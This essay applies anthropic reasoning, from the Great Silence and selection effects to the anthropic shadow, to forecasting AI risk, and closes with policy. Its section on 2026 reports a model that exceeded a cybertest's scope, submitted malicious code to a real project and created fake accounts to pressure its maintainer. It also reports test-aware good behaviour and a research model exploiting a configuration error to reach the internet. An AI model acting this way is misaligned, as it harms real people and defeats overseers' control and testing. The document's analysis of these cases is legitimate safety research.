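If the Great Silence is a warning at all, the danger behind it is unknown. If other civilizations died because they could not control advanced AI, researchers could make the warning nearly redundant by finding out how hard such AI is to control. Ruling out only the dangers that any species would think to check would not make it redundant.

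### From evolution to engineering

Other forecasts about AI also rely on a single history. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers can probably produce it too. Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people flew.

Shulman and Bostrom object that, because of an observation selection effect, we could exist even if intelligence evolved on just one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Engineers might then be trying to repeat something that evolution achieved on only one of an enormous number of planets.

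Shulman and Bostrom also considered rerunning evolution on a computer. They put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10²⁵, and found that simulating a billion years of this neural activity within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The best supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so a century of progress at that rate would only reach about the bottom of the range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

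To get around the selection effect, these arguments use the intelligence of crows and octopuses and the fact that we arrived with about a billion years of Earth's habitable time left. If evolution needed n hard steps, the chance of finishing this early is roughly 0.8ⁿ, where 0.8 is the approximate fraction of the habitable time that we used. That chance is 21 percent for seven steps and about 1 percent for 20, so our ancestors are unlikely to have passed through dozens of very hard steps by luck.

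The self-indication assumption (SIA) makes such evidence almost unnecessary. Under SIA, even if all other considerations made the hard scenario a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy one, we should still conclude that the easy one is at least a trillion times as probable as the hard one. Readers who distrusted SIA's conclusion about the Great Filter have the same reason to distrust this one.

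*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". That argument was reasonable when there was little other evidence, but engineers have since built systems that do a growing share of AI research, so we can now measure much of what it was used to predict. It also can't be used to estimate how safe AI will be, just as birds showed that flight was possible but not how often aircraft would crash.

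### The other hominins

Bailey compares AI to a second intelligent species, which suggests a darker forecast. Modern humans outlasted the Neanderthals and every other human species, and if AI becomes more capable than we are, perhaps we will die out as they did.

The selection effect guarantees only that whoever asks the question belongs to a surviving species. It doesn't require the other human species to have disappeared, so their absence is evidence that coexistence can fail. But the extinctions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because our species spread into all their territories and the cases are therefore not independent. Small populations, inbreeding and changes in climate may also have contributed.

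Intelligence alone doesn't explain which species survived alongside humans. Crows are less intelligent than we are and live comfortably in our cities. Neanderthals were much more like us, but they needed the same land and hunted the same animals, and they died out. The analogy therefore supports a conditional forecast that a more capable rival is dangerous to those who need the same resources. AI could become such a rival if it had its own uses for land and energy.

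Neanderthals also had no part in making modern humans, so they couldn't choose our ancestors' motives, test them in advance or switch them off. AI developers can try to do all three, but how much this helps depends on how well their methods work, which we can't judge from the fate of the Neanderthals.

### Surviving so far

Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that the risk from AI is low, though optimists sometimes cite it, because chatbots came into wide use only about four years ago. We had a 99.6 percent chance of surviving those years if the yearly risk of extinction was 0.1 percent, and an 81 percent chance if it was 5 percent. Our survival therefore favors the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and even that assumes the systems of 2022 were as dangerous as the future systems that pessimists fear.

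Longer records raise a different problem. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that we underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented us from existing, an effect they called the *anthropic shadow*.

Suppose geologists find traces of ten great impacts in the past billion years, and each had an even chance of wiping out our ancestors. Planets that still have observers will show, on average, half as many impacts as the true rate implies. Among these planets, a record of exactly ten impacts is about seven times as probable at a true rate of 20 per billion years as at a rate of ten.

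Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no such bias. The example shows how the shadow can vanish. A planet is about 150 times as likely to survive if the rate is ten as if it is 20, and if we count our survival as evidence, this more than cancels the factor of seven. The odds become about 21 to 1 in favor of ten. In general, the probability of surviving with a record of k impacts at a rate λ per billion years is proportional to

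λᵏ e^(−λ) × (1 − q)ᵏ

where q is the chance that one impact kills everyone. The last factor doesn't contain λ, so it has no effect on our estimate of the rate. The best estimate is simply the number of impacts we see.

The disagreement is about whether to count our survival as evidence, the same question that divided Carter and Whitmire over the origin of life. The case for counting it is strongest for recent dangers, because people in 1945 could have bet on whether humanity would last until 2026, and some of them are still alive to see the result.

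The anthropic shadow may have only a modest effect even for ancient dangers. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) accepts that the effect exists but calculates that, in most plausible cases, accounting for it shortens Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100, which leaves at least millions of years. Turchin worries more that a natural catastrophe may be overdue and that a small human action could set it off.

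Some have also applied the anthropic shadow to the future. The online essay *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* suggests taking seriously the possibility that a disaster short of extinction will delay advanced AI by years or decades, and considers an AI-linked bioterror attack and a war between the United States and China the most likely forms. But suppose AI will certainly kill everyone by 2035 unless such a disaster intervenes, and the chance of one is 10 percent. Anyone alive in 2036 will remember a disaster, but the chance today is still 10 percent, because the people who die in the other 90 percent of cases also exist now, and we may be among them.

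For AI, the most useful point about the anthropic shadow is that it doesn't remove incidents too small to kill everyone from the record. When q, the probability that an incident kills everyone, is close to zero, survivors see nearly all such incidents, so we can count them like any other accidents.

### What 2026 has shown

Forecasters had several such incidents to study in 2026, as well as new measurements of how fast AI was advancing. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's findings that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance tentatively accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the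 old one, depending on the method. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

These arguments are mainly evidence about how soon dangerous systems might arrive. Faster progress leaves less time to make them safe, but it doesn't determine how hard that is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

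A test that went wrong bears more directly on control of AI. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

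During the attack, the model had described its targets as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained its behavior by replaying the scenario without internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said an attack would harm real people.

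This is strong evidence that the training methods of 2026 do not reliably produce restraint during long tasks, at least with safeguards off, but weaker evidence about whether better methods will. The results also show why good behavior in a test may not be reassuring. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 attacked less, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognized that it might be in a test.

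OpenAI's pause is evidence about both control and cooperation. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the safeguards OpenAI set out in *Managing frontier AI risk*, including a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI admits that a more capable model might still get past its barriers.

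With the payoffs in the arms race table, no company would stop on its own, so OpenAI's pause is evidence that those payoffs don't fully explain how companies behave. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI also held back a new model that month because it "didn't quite meet the bar". But an 11-day pause is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival companies, and *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that agreement might be difficult.

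Governments have gone less far. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to share information about AI dangers. Trump later said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. Each side loses little by sharing warnings, but the arms race table shows why slowing down is difficult.

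### Forecasts from Earth and from the sky

The forecasters who responded to METR's findings reasoned from data about AI research. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that because progress depends partly on computing power, which was not growing twice as fast, better algorithms must have been arriving two to three times as fast as before. If experiments and researchers' labor contribute equally to finding better algorithms, and only labor sped up, it must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates a speedup of about ten times. By a naive extrapolation, superintelligence could follow within a year.

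Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the report's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might still slow it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects that such a rapid transition to superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

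None of these steps depends on what happened to other civilizations. The Great Silence would be a poor substitute for them because it is evidence only about whether the whole path from dead matter to a visible civilization succeeds. It can't show how quickly algorithms improve or whether computing power will run short, and it gives no dates. Someone who accepted Cotra's estimate and then learned that the Galaxy was full of ruined planets might become more pessimistic about the outcome, but would have no reason to change the estimated year.

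People who do use the silence to forecast AI risk reach quite different forecasts. Grace's argument from SIA alarmed Hanson, but Shulman and Bostrom report that Grace also used SIA to argue that the most capable kinds of AI are less likely to be possible. A powerful AI should be better than its makers at crossing interstellar space, so if SIA favors the view that many species arise but never cross it, it also favors the view that no AI can become that powerful. Shulman and Bostrom note that the strength of this inference depends on how plausible we find other explanations of the Great Filter, and that it may not matter if we are probably living in a simulation.

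General arguments can also draw on direct evidence. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen 2019) examines the idea that, before we look at any evidence, we are very unlikely to be among the most important people who will ever live. We would be among them if this century is a turning point and humanity has a vast future. So the more convinced we become that AI makes this century decisive, the more reason this argument gives us to expect a short future. Mogensen finds that it avoids the main flaw of the older doomsday argument but thinks we don't have to accept its conclusion. We could also respond by doubting that our century is so important, and we can only judge how much to doubt it by looking at direct evidence about AI.

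### Precautions that everyone would take

Garrett's call for strict regulation of AI doesn't depend on the filter hypothesis. If regulation would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 10 percent, it would be very valuable whether other civilizations in the Galaxy died out or never existed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before they continue a major training run, and that proposal doesn't depend on the hypothesis either. Failures such as those in the July test are reason enough to consider such measures.

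The filter hypothesis may weaken the case for obvious precautions. Suppose that only one species in 1,000 survives AI, and that half of all species run an obvious safety test and stop if their AI fails it. The test can then have saved at most one in 500 of the species that used it. Anyone who believes in such a strong filter should expect obvious precautions to fail and look for measures that other species would have been unlikely to try.

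The consequences for policy depend on why those precautions fail. In the earlier example, the silence left a 13 percent probability for the deadly hypothesis, on which one species in 1,000 survives, and 87 percent for the mild one, on which half do. If regulation would raise our chance of survival under the mild hypothesis from 50 to 60 percent, it would add 8.7 percentage points to our overall chance. If species die under the deadly hypothesis even when they regulate AI, doubling our tiny chance there would add only about a hundredth of a point. In that case, we should choose policies almost entirely as if the mild hypothesis were true.

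But perhaps those species die because they never agree on rules, and effective rules would have saved them. If regulation would give us a 60 percent chance of surviving under the deadly hypothesis too, it would gain nearly eight more points. The silence is equally probable whether precautions don't work or nobody adopts them. To learn which problem we have, we need evidence from Earth, such as tests of whether safeguards hold against capable models and records of what companies and governments do when slowing down is expensive.
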